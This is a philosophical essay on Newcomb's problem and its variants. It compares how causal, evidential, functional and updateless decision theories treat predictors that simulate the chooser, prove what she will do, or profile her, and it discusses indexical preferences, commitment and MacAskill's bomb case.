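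If the predictor also told you that you were the original, and you knew this was true, you should take both boxes, and neither Neal nor Aaronson would have any reason to disagree. But you would have trouble knowing that it was true. Suppose that she always says this to originals and says it to a fraction *f* of copies. If your credence in being the copy was 1/2 before she spoke, it should now be *f*/(1 + *f*), which is below 1/1001 only if *f* is below 1/1000. To justify taking both boxes, you would have to trust her to lie to fewer than one copy in a thousand, even though you know that she routinely tells copies, falsely, that she has already predicted what they will do.

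Suppose the predictor never tells a copy that it is the original. You can then trust her assurance that you are the original, but her method becomes unreliable. A copy that knows her rule and hears no assurance can work out that it is a copy. If it cares about the original, it takes one box. She wrongly predicts that the original will do the same and fills the real box, but the original, who has heard the assurance, takes both and leaves with $1,001,000. To predict causal decision theorists reliably, she must either deceive their copies or stop using copies.

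Nozick strengthened the case for two-boxing by imagining a friend who can see into both boxes and who, whatever he sees, would want you to take both. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* argues that the friend may not be there, since the predictor may be simulating you without him, and that if he is there and understands the situation, he will advise taking one box. This is only partly right. If the predictor has simulated the friend too, he is as unsure as you are whether he is real, and he should advise one box. But a friend who knew that you were both real should still want you to take both. His advice would be good for the real you, but you don't know whether you are real or a simulation.

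A reader of Aaronson's post worried instead that, in a simulated world, the predictor can wait for you to choose before deciding what the boxes contain, so her claim to have filled them already means nothing. Aaronson replied that your goal is still to maximise the earnings of the real you, whose boxes obey ordinary physics. Nobody can spend simulated money, so it doesn't matter what the copy finds in its box.

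### Transparent boxes

In one variant of the problem, both boxes are transparent, so you can see whether the million is there before you choose. Neal reports that defenders of both EDT and CDT widely think you should take both boxes. If you can already see the million dollars, taking only one box seems to gain you nothing.

But a runner can show a copy a million dollars that don't exist. Suppose she runs two copies and shows one a full box and the other an empty box. She fills the real box if both copies take one box and leaves it empty if both take two. She also needs a default for when they disagree, since some people would take both boxes if the million were there and only one if it weren't. As Neal points out, no prediction about such a person could be correct. Suppose she leaves the box empty by default.

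Whether the real box is full or empty, there are now two copies and one original. Halfers and thirders therefore agree that before you look at the box, your credence in being a copy should be 2/3. If you then see a full box, you are either the copy who was shown a full box or the original in a world where the real box is full. Your credence in being a copy should now be 1/2 if you are certain that the real box is full, and higher if you aren't. The same reasoning applies if you see an empty box, so in either case your credence should be at least 1/2, which is far above 1/1001.

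If you are a copy, your choice matters only if the other copy takes one box. If your credence that you are a copy is 1/2, CDT recommends taking one box as long as you think the chance that the other copy does so is above 1 in 1,000. You should therefore take the visible million and leave the visible $1,000. By the same calculation, you should also take only the million-dollar box when you can see that it is empty, even though you will get nothing if you are the original. Few people would find this easy. If the predictor had instead run a single copy and shown it a full box, you could infer from an empty box that you were the original, and take both.

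### Is it still Newcomb's problem?

In the standard version of Newcomb's problem, the chooser knows the set-up and is certain that the predictor has already filled the boxes. Someone who wonders whether she is a simulation is not certain of this. A critic can therefore accept all the calculations above but say that they apply to a different problem, and that CDT still recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

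Neal thinks Newcomb's problem fails as a counterexample to CDT whether or not the case with a simulation counts as an instance of it. If it does count, CDT recommends one box and its followers get rich. If it doesn't, he thinks there is no Newcomb's problem with a nearly perfect predictor, because only a simulation could predict people so well. Nobody can then use our strong intuition in favour of one-boxing against a nearly perfect predictor as evidence against CDT.

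But the prover can predict a simple program perfectly without simulating it. Neal sets programs aside because he takes the standard problem to be about how humans should decide. If the prover can predict the chooser, Newcomb's problem can still have a perfect predictor without a copy of the chooser, and CDT still recommends taking both boxes.

### Why the causal difference should count

Neal argues that it isn't arbitrary to take one box from the runner and two from an equally accurate profiler, because CDT is a theory about what your acts bring about, and the two cases differ in that respect. Your act may be the one that fills the runner's box, but nothing you could now be doing affects the profiler's. Your choice matches the profiler's forecast only because both have causes in your past.

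One-boxers will reply that people who take one box from a good profiler also tend to leave with more money. To make this reply less compelling, Neal describes an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes the same prediction about everybody. You know that either 80% or 20% of the population take one box, but you have no idea which. If most people take one box, the predictor puts a million in everyone's opaque box. Otherwise, she leaves them all empty.

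Suppose you begin with even odds that you belong to a one-boxing population, and you think of yourself as typical. If you take one box, that probability becomes (0.5 × 0.8)/(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. Your choice is good evidence about what is in your box, so EDT recommends taking one box. But everybody's opaque box has the same contents, so the two-boxers always leave with exactly $1,000 more than the one-boxers, and the objection that two-boxers end up poorer does not apply.

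Neal thinks an ordinary profiler differs from this case only in having more categories. He imagines a town of Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet and reading, and perhaps in how they tend to approach Newcomb's problem. The predictor might use church lists, library records or bowling scores. Neal thinks that if you knew exactly how all these things linked your choice to her forecast, you would plainly take both boxes. Since this holds whatever the links are, you should take both even without knowing them.

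The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, rejects this last step. Your choice is evidence about what is in the box before you learn the details, but not afterwards, so he sees nothing wrong with choosing differently in the two situations. The impersonal problem doesn't refute him, because one-boxers and two-boxers find the same thing in the opaque box in that problem, whereas they often find different things with an ordinary profiler. Neal's examples are persuasive mainly to people who already think you should smoke in the lesion case.

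Defenders of the asymmetry find it no stranger than CDT's advice about signing a contract that binds you to one-box, which depends on whether the predictor has already studied you. If you didn't know whether she had, CDT would tell you to sign as long as there was a reasonable chance that she hadn't. You are in this position when you face the runner, but when you face the profiler or the prover, you know it is too late to affect the prediction.

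## The case that the predictor's method should not matter

The argument for one-boxing against the runner and two-boxing against the prover depends on what your act can cause. People who reject this argument usually start from the winnings. If both predictors are perfect, you win $1,000,000 whenever you take one box and $1,000 whenever you take both, whichever predictor you face.

### From equal winnings to equal choices

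Cooper and colleagues have a framework that makes this observation exact. They describe a predictor by her dependence function. Let *p* be the probability that you take one box, and let *F*(*p*) be the probability that she fills the opaque box. The expected payoff of your policy, as judged before the problem begins, is

*V*(*p*) = *F*(*p*) × $1,000,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000.

The runner has a copy choose once using your policy and predicts that you will choose the same way, so *F*(*p*) = *p* and *V*(*p*) = $1,000 + *p* × $999,000. The prover has the same dependence function if she works out *p* and then fills the box with probability *p*. Her method affects *V* only through *F*.

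We can now state the argument for method-independence in steps:

1. Whatever policy you have, the runner and the prover fill the opaque box with the same probability.
2. Each combination of your act and the box's contents pays the same against both.
3. So each policy has the same expected payoff against both.
4. If each policy has the same expected payoff against both, nothing that should matter to your choice differs between them.
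5. If nothing that should matter to your choice differs between them, you should make the same choice against both.
6. So you should make the same choice against both.

A causalist can grant steps 1 and 2, which are part of the set-up, and can grant step 3 if "expected payoff" means the average winnings of people with that policy. Cooper and colleagues define it roughly this way, by conditioning on the policy, and note that this is EDT's notion of a policy's value. Step 3 is false under CDT's notion, which makes a policy's value depend on when you evaluate it and on how the predictor works.

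The causalist therefore rejects step 4, because she thinks it matters whether her present act might be the one that fills the box. The framework leaves this out because it doesn't record what you observe in each situation. She can reply that the two predictors look alike in step 3 only because of this omission. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that without observations there may not be enough information to say what ordinary CDT would recommend. Someone with indexical preferences can reject step 4 for another reason, which is that the runner creates a person they might be and the prover doesn't.

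Defenders of step 4 have to explain why these differences shouldn't count. Some try to show that the prover has a copy of you after all, while others think it doesn't matter whether it has one.

### Counting a forecast as a copy

Cooper and colleagues tentatively suggest that anything certain to act as you do counts as a copy of you. If so, the prover has a copy of you, and you should think that you might be her forecast. If you give this a probability of one half, CDT's calculation for the runner also applies to the prover, and one-boxing gains $499,500 against either of them. This would suit a causalist who wanted to keep CDT and still treat all perfect predictors alike.

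The problem, again, is that a forecast on a slip of paper can match your choice without giving you any reason to think you might be the slip, because you can see two boxes and a slip of paper can't see.

A functionalist might answer that "seeing two boxes" just means responding to the boxes in the right way. This helps with the abridger, whose short program responds to the predictor's record as you do. It helps less with the prover. She responds to the record, because she would have written a different forecast if the record had been worse, but she also knows that she is a predictor, and you know that you aren't. If her whole activity is what functions like you, it has evidence that you lack, and if only the forecast does, it has no evidence.

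So identification by function would support step 4 if it were right, but it asks you to doubt who you are even when your evidence seems to settle it. (Whether it could be made to work for every predictor, including those who are often wrong, is partly a mathematical question.)

### Choosing for every place the procedure runs

Functional decision theory reaches the same conclusion even if you have no doubt about who you are. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that a predictor builds some representation of you, and they don't think it matters whether this is a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation. You and the representation are like two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. The calculators may differ in design, but if both work properly, both will display 7336 for 6288 + 1048.

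They call this relation subjunctive dependence. Two physical systems subjunctively depend on a function when both compute it. Causal dependence is a special case, as when a scribe in Paris writes down what a calculator displays. A coincidental similarity does not count as subjunctive dependence. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

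An agent who follows CDT imagines changing her physical act and everything it causes, while an agent who follows FDT imagines changing the output of her decision procedure and everything that subjunctively depends on that output. If the FDT agent's procedure returned "both", she would take both boxes, the runner's copy would too, and the prover would find a proof that she does. She compares that world with the one in which the procedure returns "one box" and prefers the second. She calculates the same expected payoffs as an agent who follows EDT, whether the predictor runs a copy of her or proves what she will do.

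Under FDT, the choice to take only the opaque box both fills it and costs you $1,000, so against a perfect predictor your net gain is $1,000,000 minus $1,000. This differs from the argument that you may be a simulation, in which your act has only one of these effects. It fills the box if you are the simulation and costs you $1,000 if you are not.

The two arguments lead to different choices if you learn that you are the original. A causalist then has no reason left to take one box. A functional decision theorist never relied on the chance that she was the simulation, so she still takes one box, provided that the predictor worked out what her procedure returns when given this news.

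Cooper and colleagues put several other writers in this group, including Gary Drescher and Wolfgang Spohn. These writers all argue that your decision influences the contents of the box in some important sense that is not merely evidential. Roughly, the idea is that you choose a logical fact, namely what your choice is, and this fact settles both what you do and what is in the box. These writers usually want to justify taking one box without also having to justify refusing to smoke in the lesion case.

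The main difficulty is saying what would be true if the procedure returned something else. If it returns "one box" on a given input, it does so by logical necessity, so asking what would follow if it returned "both" is like asking what would follow if 6288 + 1048 were 7337. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of such questions. Their formal version of FDT must be given a graph showing what depends on the procedure's output, and they say that working out such graphs from observation is perhaps the theory's largest open problem. They think the problem is technical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow from conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory.

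They also use the calculators against CDT. They say that a causalist who imagines taking one box while the prediction stays the same is like someone imagining a working calculator that displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. A causalist can accept the comparison. If this calculator did display 3159, it would be broken, and the one on the other side of the globe would still display 7336. The functional decision theorist will answer that a person who is deliberating is working out the sum, not wondering whether to malfunction. Both possibilities are real, and the two sides disagree about which one a deliberator should consider.

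FDT supports step 4 for the runner and the prover because both forecasts depend on what the procedure returns. This doesn't show that every accurate predictor's forecast depends on it, and it can be hard to tell whether two processes compute the same thing.

### Paying to change the predictor

We can also test step 4 by asking what someone who rejects it would pay for. Suppose that Clara, a causal decision theorist, takes one box from predictors who simulate her and two from those who don't. She only wants the original Clara to go home with as much money as possible. Next week she will face a perfect prover, who has not yet studied her. Someone offers, for a fee, to replace the prover with a perfect runner.

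Clara knows that she would take both boxes from the prover and get $1,000, but would take one box from the runner and get $1,000,000. She should therefore be willing to pay up to $999,000 to face the runner instead of the prover. If the fee is $998,000, she ends up with $2,000, which is $1,000 more than she would get by refusing.

| Chooser | Winnings against the prover | Winnings against the runner | Most she would pay for the replacement |
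|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Always takes both | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Clara | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $999,000 |

This looks absurd, because the prover offers Clara everything the runner does. If she kept her money and took one box from the prover, she would get the whole million.

But when Clara gets the offer, she can only predict next week's choice, not make it. If she is right that she will take both boxes from the prover, paying for the replacement does leave her richer. Similarly, a man who knows he will eat all the chocolate in the house might pay a little more per gram for a small bar. The comparison is imperfect because he considers his later choice a lapse, while Clara is paying to avoid a situation in which she expects to choose rationally by taking both boxes.

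Causal decision theorists are used to this, since CDT also tells you to sign a contract to one-box if the predictor has yet to study you. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) explains that most decision theorists don't find the contract case a compelling objection, because you lose your influence over the box between signing and choosing. The paper adds that evidentialists would be hypocritical to complain. If both boxes are going to be transparent, EDT recommends paying to commit to one box before you see what they contain, but taking both once you have looked.

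Clara has the same defence. The prover will make the forecast after she pays and before she chooses, so she will no longer be able to influence it when she chooses. She would be just as happy to spend the money on a contract that bound her to take one box from the prover, which suggests that she is paying to change her own choice and does not value simulation for its own sake.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't accept the defence. They point out that CDT advises its followers to stop using it in future problems of this kind as soon as they can, and they prefer to reserve the word "rational" for ways of deciding that the correct theory endorses. They report that some causalists, including James Joyce, accept the inconsistency and think it rational. Whether Clara's payment counts against her depends on who is right. If paying for a commitment can be rational, Clara is showing foresight, and the example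 adds no new objection to CDT.

### Twins who know who they are

Yudkowsky and Soares begin with a problem that has no predictor. You and a psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each of you either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, you each get $1,000,000, and if both defect, you each get $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. This is the same as letting each of you either send the other $1,000,000 or keep $1,000.

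Suppose the twins are deterministic computer programs with the same code and the same inputs, and each wants money only for itself. Unless a machine breaks down, they will either both cooperate or both defect, and each prefers the outcome in which both cooperate. CDT still recommends defecting, because neither twin can affect the other's choice, and each gets $1,000 more by defecting, whatever the other chooses.

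Critics of CDT think that this is plainly the wrong advice, and that doubt about who you are can't put it right. You may well not know which twin you are. But if *c* is your credence that you are the first twin, the gain from cooperating is

*c* × (−$1,000) + (1 − *c*) × (−$1,000) = −$1,000,

whatever *c* is. Against the runner, doubt helped because the copy's act could enrich the person that both of you cared about. Here, the million you send always goes to somebody else.

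The calculation depends on what the twins want. Suppose instead that each wants the first twin to be rich, whether or not she is the first twin herself. Cooperating then costs the first twin $1,000 if you are her and brings her $1,000,000 if you aren't, so at even odds the expected gain is $499,500, the same as with the runner. A causalist can therefore say that doubt about which twin you are rescues CDT for people with such preferences. But the problem is about two people who each want money for themselves, and most decision theorists don't think it is their job to tell people what to want.

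The critics also describe a case in which neither twin doubts who she is. One room has a large A on the wall and the other a large B, but the letter does not affect either program's deliberation about the money. The twins will still make the same choice, and cooperating seems just as sensible as before. If so, doubt about who you were did not make it sensible. The critics draw the same lesson about Newcomb's problem. If you feel that you should take one box from a perfect predictor, this is probably because you expect one-boxing to go with a full box, and you would expect the same with the prover.

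One reply accepts the critics' advice but rejects their usual description of the case, that you have a strange kind of control over your distant twin. According to the reply, this control seems strange only because the critics assume that "you" refers to one particular machine. If the same program runs in two places and has seen the same things in both, there is no further fact about which one is you, so there is nothing to be unsure about. Once the twins see different letters on their walls, they are no longer identical, but the part of them that decides about the money still is. The calculation they share controls both decisions, without either twin controlling the other. Two strangers who reason their way to the same conclusion about a simple game are in a similar position, even though they would respond very differently to other tasks.

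This reply supports method-independence better than the idea of control at a distance does, because a prover who can't tell what you would draw may still go through the calculation that settles how many boxes you take. It fits less well with the argument that you may be a simulation, because you can't divide your credence between the original and the copy if "you" already refers to both.

The case of perfect twins also bears on some predictors who make mistakes. We can think of a prover who is right 97.5% of the time as someone who reasons correctly in 95% of cases and guesses by tossing a coin in the rest. CDT and its rivals agree that you should take both boxes if she is guessing, and they agree on how to average over the cases, so any disagreement about this prover must be about the cases in which she reasons correctly. This argument works well for a prover who sometimes makes mistakes,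 but it isn't clear that it works for a profiler, who may never have reasoned about you at all.

A causalist who would defect against her twin can resist all of this. She already agrees that one-boxers do better and still takes both boxes, so she can agree that twins who cooperate do better and still defect. The twin case is awkward mainly for Neal and Aaronson's position, which was attractive because it let you keep CDT and still get the million.

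### A bet that causal decision theorists lose

The usual reply to the argument that one-boxers end up richer is that two-boxers never had the chance to be rich. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore looked for a problem in which a causal decision theorist gives money away when she could have kept it.

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and you may buy at most one. Yesterday, she put $3 in each box that she predicted you would not buy, and you both believe that her prediction has a 75% chance of being right. If you buy a box, there is a 25% chance that it contains $3, so you expect to lose $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25. EDT and FDT recommend buying neither box.

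CDT treats yesterday's prediction as fixed. Let *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ be your probabilities that she predicted you would buy neither box, the first box, and the second box. There is money in the first box with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂ and in the second with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. These add to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. Buying that box seems worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so CDT recommends buying. Once you have paid, you will conclude from your choice that the box is probably empty, and regret buying it.

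In a second version, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and on Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale if you pay her $0.20. You can foresee that you would buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so CDT recommends paying. You then lose $0.20 for certain, although you could have refused both offers and lost nothing. Clara's payment can be defended because she will lose her influence over the prover's forecast between paying and choosing. That defence isn't available here, because the seller made her prediction before Monday and nothing relevant happens between your two decisions.

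The seller can profit even if she predicts your choice only slightly better than chance, because she can reduce the $3 to a sum just above $2. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare the bet to rock-paper-scissors, in which most people follow patterns that others can exploit. One online program had played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and had reportedly won 61% more often than it had lost. If you choose by tossing a coin that the seller can't predict, you can make money from the original offer, but she can change the offer to leave both boxes empty whenever she sees you tossing one.

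The seller's offer closely resembles the Frustrater, an earlier problem by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells that includes an attractive safe option. Solomon's *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* defends CDT there by appealing to risk aversion. A sufficiently cautious causalist could also refuse the seller's boxes. However, Oesterheld and Conitzer stipulate that their buyer is risk-neutral, and only a very cautious buyer would turn down what looks like an even chance of gaining $2 or losing $1. They suggest that CDT could instead use several probability distributions at once and judge each option by the worst of them. This version of CDT would refuse the seller's boxes and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They regard the bet as a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT.

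If the seller predicts by proof, Clara reasons exactly as an orthodox causalist does and loses the same money. If the seller predicts by running a copy of her, Clara may lose money too. Suppose the seller predicts perfectly, and Clara thinks she is as likely to be the copy as the original and is sure that her counterpart will buy nothing. If she is the copy, buying a box makes no difference to the original, who will keep her dollar anyway. If she is the original, both boxes are full, and buying one gains her $2. She therefore expects to gain $1 by buying, so she can't settle on refusing, even though that is her best policy if she can't randomise.

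The bet is thus an argument against holding the prediction fixed while you consider different acts. It supports step 4 only indirectly, by making FDT and EDT look better than the theories that reject that step.

### Two-boxing against everyone

An orthodox causalist who knows that she is real has zero credence that she is a copy, so one-boxing costs her $1,000 whether the predictor is the runner, the prover or the profiler. She therefore takes both boxes from all three, and satisfies method-independence as fully as functional decision theorists do. Like them, she would pay nothing to replace the prover with the runner.

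Method-independence therefore doesn't tell you how many boxes to take. An argument for one-boxing needs a further premise, such as that you should always act on the policy with the highest expected payoff as judged before the problem begins. Causalists and their opponents were already arguing about something close to that premise. Yudkowsky and Soares agree with causalists that some problems reward irrationality. A predictor might reward only people who always choose whichever act comes first in the alphabet, and nobody would adopt alphabetical decision theory as a result. But they argue that Newcomb's predictor is different because she responds only to what you will do, regardless of how you decide.

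Satisfying method-independence is also not clearly a virtue in itself. Clara is inconsistent by the standard of step 6, but she never does worse than the causalist who always takes both boxes. Both get $1,000 from the prover, while from the runner Clara gets $1,000,000 and the other causalist gets $1,000.

Many causalists would still prefer to two-box whatever the predictor's method. In *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, Solomon calls universal two-boxing CDT's "raison d'être". Sandgren and Williamson try to preserve it while answering Arif Ahmed's objection that CDT goes wrong when the past has already determined your choice, but Solomon doubts that their version of CDT can recommend two-boxing in every case.

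The uniform two-boxer has a more immediate problem when she faces the runner, which simulates her, because she has to know that she is real and not the simulated copy. She can insist that Newcomb's problem stipulates this. But if she admits even a 1% chance that she is the copy, and she would want the original to have the money, then by her own theory she should take one box from the runner and both from the prover, which doesn't simulate her.

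## The case that preferences about oneself justify the difference

The arguments so far for taking one box from the runner depend on a copy wanting its original to be rich. Causal decision theory doesn't require that preference, and a copy might care only about its own future.

On one view, preferences like these make the runner and the prover different. To make her forecast, the runner creates someone who may be you and who may have something to gain or lose. The prover only writes symbols on a page, where nothing good or bad can happen to you. If you have indexical preferences, the two methods can lead to outcomes that differ in ways you care about, even when the original's winnings are the same. You can then reject the premise that nothing relevant differs between the two predictors without adopting an unusual theory of rationality.

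This is a good reason to reject the premise, but it doesn't support one-boxing against the runner in the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem. In that version, someone with wholly indexical preferences should take both boxes whichever predictor they face.

### How much does the copy have to care?

Let *p* be your credence that you are the copy. Let *c* be the value that you would place, as the copy, on each dollar the original receives, and let *s* be the value you would place on each simulated dollar of your own. We can measure both against a real dollar in your own pocket, so *c* = 1 means that you would care about the original's money as if it were yours. (These letters stood for other things in earlier calculations.)

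As before, taking both boxes gains you $1,000 if you are the original. If you are the copy, taking one box is worth *c* × $1,000,000 to you, but you also give up a simulated $1,000, which is worth *s* × $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better when

*p* × *c* × 1,000,000 > (1 − *p*) × 1,000 + *p* × *s* × 1,000.

The earlier figure of $499,500 for the gain from one-boxing comes from setting *p* = 1/2, *c* = 1 and *s* = 0. Setting *s* to 0 makes sense if the predictor deletes the copy as soon as it has chosen, because the copy has no time to spend anything. If she lets the simulation keep running and it includes shops, *s* could be as high as 1.

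| Credence that you are the copy | *c* must be above this if *s* = 0 | *c* must be above this if *s* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 1/10 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| 1/100 | 0.099 | 0.100 |

At even odds, then, the copy needs very little goodwill toward the original. If its *c* were below 0.001, it would prefer a real $1,000 for itself to $1,000,000 for the original. Many people might feel that way about a stranger, but the original isn't a stranger. If the copy remembers having children, those children live outside the simulation and would benefit from the million. Wanting them to have it isn't selfish.

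Now suppose that *c* really is 0. The left side of the inequality is then 0, and the right side is positive unless you are certain that you are the copy and simulated money is worthless. A wholly indexical chooser should therefore take both boxes from the runner even if she is 99.9% sure that she is the copy. She takes both from the prover too, so the predictor's method makes no difference to her. (A copy that resented its coming deletion might even have a negative *c*, and take both boxes out of revenge.)

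So in the ordinary problem, CDT treats the runner and the prover differently only if the copy cares about someone other than itself. This is awkward for anyone who explains the different treatment by selfishness.

### When the copy has a future of its own

Indexical preferences do make a difference if the copy's own fate depends on its choice. Suppose that Oscar cares only about what happens to himself, whoever he turns out to be, so his *c* is 0. He faces a runner who deletes the copy only if it takes both boxes. If it takes one, she moves it to a simulated town, where it lives happily for thirty years. Oscar would value those thirty years at $20,000.

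If Oscar gives himself an even chance of being the copy, taking one box has an expected gain of 1/2 × $20,000 − 1/2 × $1,000 = $9,500. A prover can't send anybody to the seaside, so taking one box against a prover costs him $1,000.

| Predictor | Oscar's gain from taking one box |
|---|---|
| Runner who deletes every copy | −$500 |
| Runner who spares copies that take one box | +$9,500 |
| Runner who spares copies that take both | −$10,500 |
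| Prover | −$1,000 |

All four predictors fill the real box for the same policies, and only what happens to the copy changes Oscar's choice. When he takes one box from the runner who spares one-boxers, the original finds $1,000,000 in the opaque box as a side effect. If Oscar is the copy, he would take one box even if the real box were going to stay empty.

A kind person with no indexical preferences would also count thirty happy years as a reason for the copy to take one box. Oscar, who isn't kind, counts them only because they may be his, and he would stop counting them if he found out that he was the original.

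Defenders of method-independence can fairly reply that their principle covers only predictors who offer the same payoffs, and that thirty years by the sea is a payoff. On this reading, Oscar's case isn't a counterexample, because the runner has changed the payoffs as well as the method. But the reply makes the principle harder to apply. Before you can say that the chooser should make the same choice with a runner as with a prover, you have to know what will happen to the copy, and whether the chooser cares about it for its own sake, as a possible self, or not at all.

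### The bomb

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a case in which you are the last person in the universe and must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100.

A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of you to find out which box you would take. If the simulation took the right box, she put a bomb in the left one. If it took the left box, she left that box empty. She makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion cases. She left you a note saying that she predicted you would take the right box and therefore put a bomb in the left.

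CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100. Functional decision theory recommends taking the left box, even though it contains the bomb, because if your procedure returned "left", the simulation would have taken the left box too, the predictor would not have put a bomb in it, and you would have saved $100.

MacAskill thinks this advice is plainly wrong. Under a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, if you know exactly what each act will bring, you should choose the act with the best result. Here you know that taking one box will kill you and taking the other will cost you $100, so you don't need a theory of choice under uncertainty.

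The case for the left box looks better if we compare policies. Suppose that burning to death is as bad for you as losing $1 billion. If you would take the left box even with a bomb in it, you lose this amount once in a trillion trillion cases. That averages about a quadrillionth of a dollar per case, whereas you would pay $100 nearly every time if your policy were to take the right box.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a 2026 defence of a modified FDT, compares the predictor to an extortionist who encrypts a company's data and demands $100. He attacks only companies he expects to pay, because he bears costs when one refuses. He rarely attacks a company that always refuses, but if he misjudges one and attacks, it loses its data. The post concludes that "critics judge the branch; defenders judge the policy", and doubts that the word "rational" can settle which side is correct.

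The comparison makes taking the left box seem less insane, but partly for a reason that doesn't apply to the boxes. A real company that refuses to pay may discourage the next extortionist. MacAskill rules out this benefit by stipulating that you will never meet another agent or face another choice that somebody has predicted.

### What did the simulation see?

MacAskill doesn't say whether the simulation saw a bomb in the left box. If it didn't, it would have taken the left box, which was free and looked safe. The predictor would then have left the real left box empty unless she made a mistake. So if you see a bomb, you know that the predictor made a mistake and that you are real. You should pay the $100 to take the right box. UDT also recommends this, because the policy "left if there is no bomb, right if there is" costs you only $100 when the predictor errs and nothing otherwise.

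In the harder version, the simulation saw a bomb and read the same note, so when you see the bomb, you can't tell whether you are the simulation or the real person. The predictor must have written the simulation's note before she knew what the simulation would do, so the note isn't reliable evidence about what she predicted.

Suppose you are selfish in the indexical way. If you are the simulation, your choice can't matter to you, because you will cease to exist as soon as you make it. If you are real, the left box will burn you. So you should take the right box, however likely you think it is that you are the simulation, as long as you aren't certain.

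This seems an intelligible reason for paying $100, but UDT can't represent it, because it assigns value only to unmarked histories. It can weight the original's welfare more or less than the simulation's, but those weights have to be fixed before anyone looks in the box, and the selfish chooser wants them to depend on who she turns out to be.

Wei Dai, who devised UDT, regards this as a serious gap. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), he says UDT deals with indexical values only by assuming that the agent has none. UDT builds this assumption into what he calls the "type signature" of the utility function, meaning the kind of input the function takes. Since humans do seem to have indexical values, he thinks someone needs to explain what humans should do about those values.

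In the bomb case too, whether the predictor's method can affect a causalist's choice depends on whether she is selfish. A selfish causalist takes the right box whether the predictor ran a simulation or proved what she would do on seeing a bomb. A causalist who would want the original to do well if she were a simulation also takes the right box if the predictor used a proof, because she then knows that she is real. If the predictor used a simulation, her choice depends on what she expects herself to do.

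Suppose she expects to take the right box. The simulation and the original will then both see a bomb, so she is equally likely to be either. Taking the left box would save the original $100 if she is the simulation, but would kill her if she is the original, so she takes the right box, as she expected.

Now suppose she expects to take the left box. The predictor will then leave the real box empty in all but one case in a trillion trillion, so if she sees a bomb, she is almost certainly the simulation. If she is the simulation and takes the right box, the predictor will put a real bomb in the left box, and the original, who is also disposed to take the left box, will burn. She therefore takes the left box, as she expected. CDT permits her to take whichever box she is settled on taking, though settling on the right box costs the original $100 and settling on the left costs her almost nothing.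 If she doesn't care about the original, only settling on the right box is stable.

### Committing yourself before you look

An obvious objection to the selfish chooser's reasoning is that, before she opened her eyes, she would have wanted to commit herself to the left box.

At that point she has an even chance of being the original. Her expected loss is 1/2 × $100 = $50 if she is bound to take the right box, and half of a quadrillionth of a dollar if she is bound to take the left one. She would therefore pay almost $50 for a device that forced her to take the left box, even though she cares only about herself. On this diagnosis, UDT doesn't get the case wrong, and the right box looks attractive only to someone who failed to make a commitment that would have benefited her.

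She can answer that she didn't make the commitment. She is now looking at a bomb and cares only about what happens to her, so the fact that she would once have paid for a device she doesn't have is no reason to burn. This answer seems right unless something is wrong with her preferences.

*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, a forum post, suggests a way to keep the advice to take the left box without disputing any of this. It places the reason for doing so outside decision theory, as something similar to "cooperating with your past self", and claims that this gives the same recommendations in practice and is much less counterintuitive. The idea does help to explain how someone might see that the right box is better for her and still feel drawn to the left one, as she might if she had promised to take it. But people can usually say what they promised and to whom. The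 selfish chooser has promised nothing, and her past self, if she is the simulation, may have existed for only a few minutes.

Another suggestion is that she could become an updateless agent after seeing the bomb. She would adopt a utility function that counts only people who failed to bind themselves and then saw a bomb in the left box. This description picks people out without specifying which one she is, so UDT can use the function, and UDT is then supposed to recommend the right box.

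Whether it does depends on how she scores a history in which no real person ever sees a bomb. If she counts only losses, she gives 0 to that history and −$100 to one in which somebody sees a bomb and pays. She would still favour the policy of taking the left box, since it nearly always prevents the loss. She gets the opposite answer only if she values the continued life of the person who sees the bomb and gives no value to the life of an original who finds the box empty. She would then be glad that the predictor had put a bomb in the box, because otherwise nobody who mattered to her would have survived.

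Wanting the world to contain survivors of a certain description is a very odd way to be selfish. A person who wants to save her own life doesn't start out with that preference. She might reasonably want to think for a long time before replacing her own preferences with it, and she probably couldn't make the change last without some technology for rewriting her mind.

### Adding up the possible selves

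We can also try to translate indexical preferences into unmarked ones before anyone looks. Let *u*(*h*, *i*) be how good history *h* is for the chooser if she turns out to be person *i*. The proposal is to give UDT the sum over everyone she might turn out to be:

*U*(*h*) = *u*(*h*, 1) + *u*(*h*, 2) + … + *u*(*h*, *n*).

In the bomb case, the chooser might be either the original or the simulation, and the simulation's score is always 0. The sum of their scores is therefore the original's score, and UDT recommends the left box. The selfish chooser also wanted this before she opened her eyes. She had an even chance of being either person, so her expected value for a policy was half the sum, and she ranked the policies in the same order as UDT. In simple cases like this, an indexically selfish person would want to commit herself to UDT with the summed utility function.

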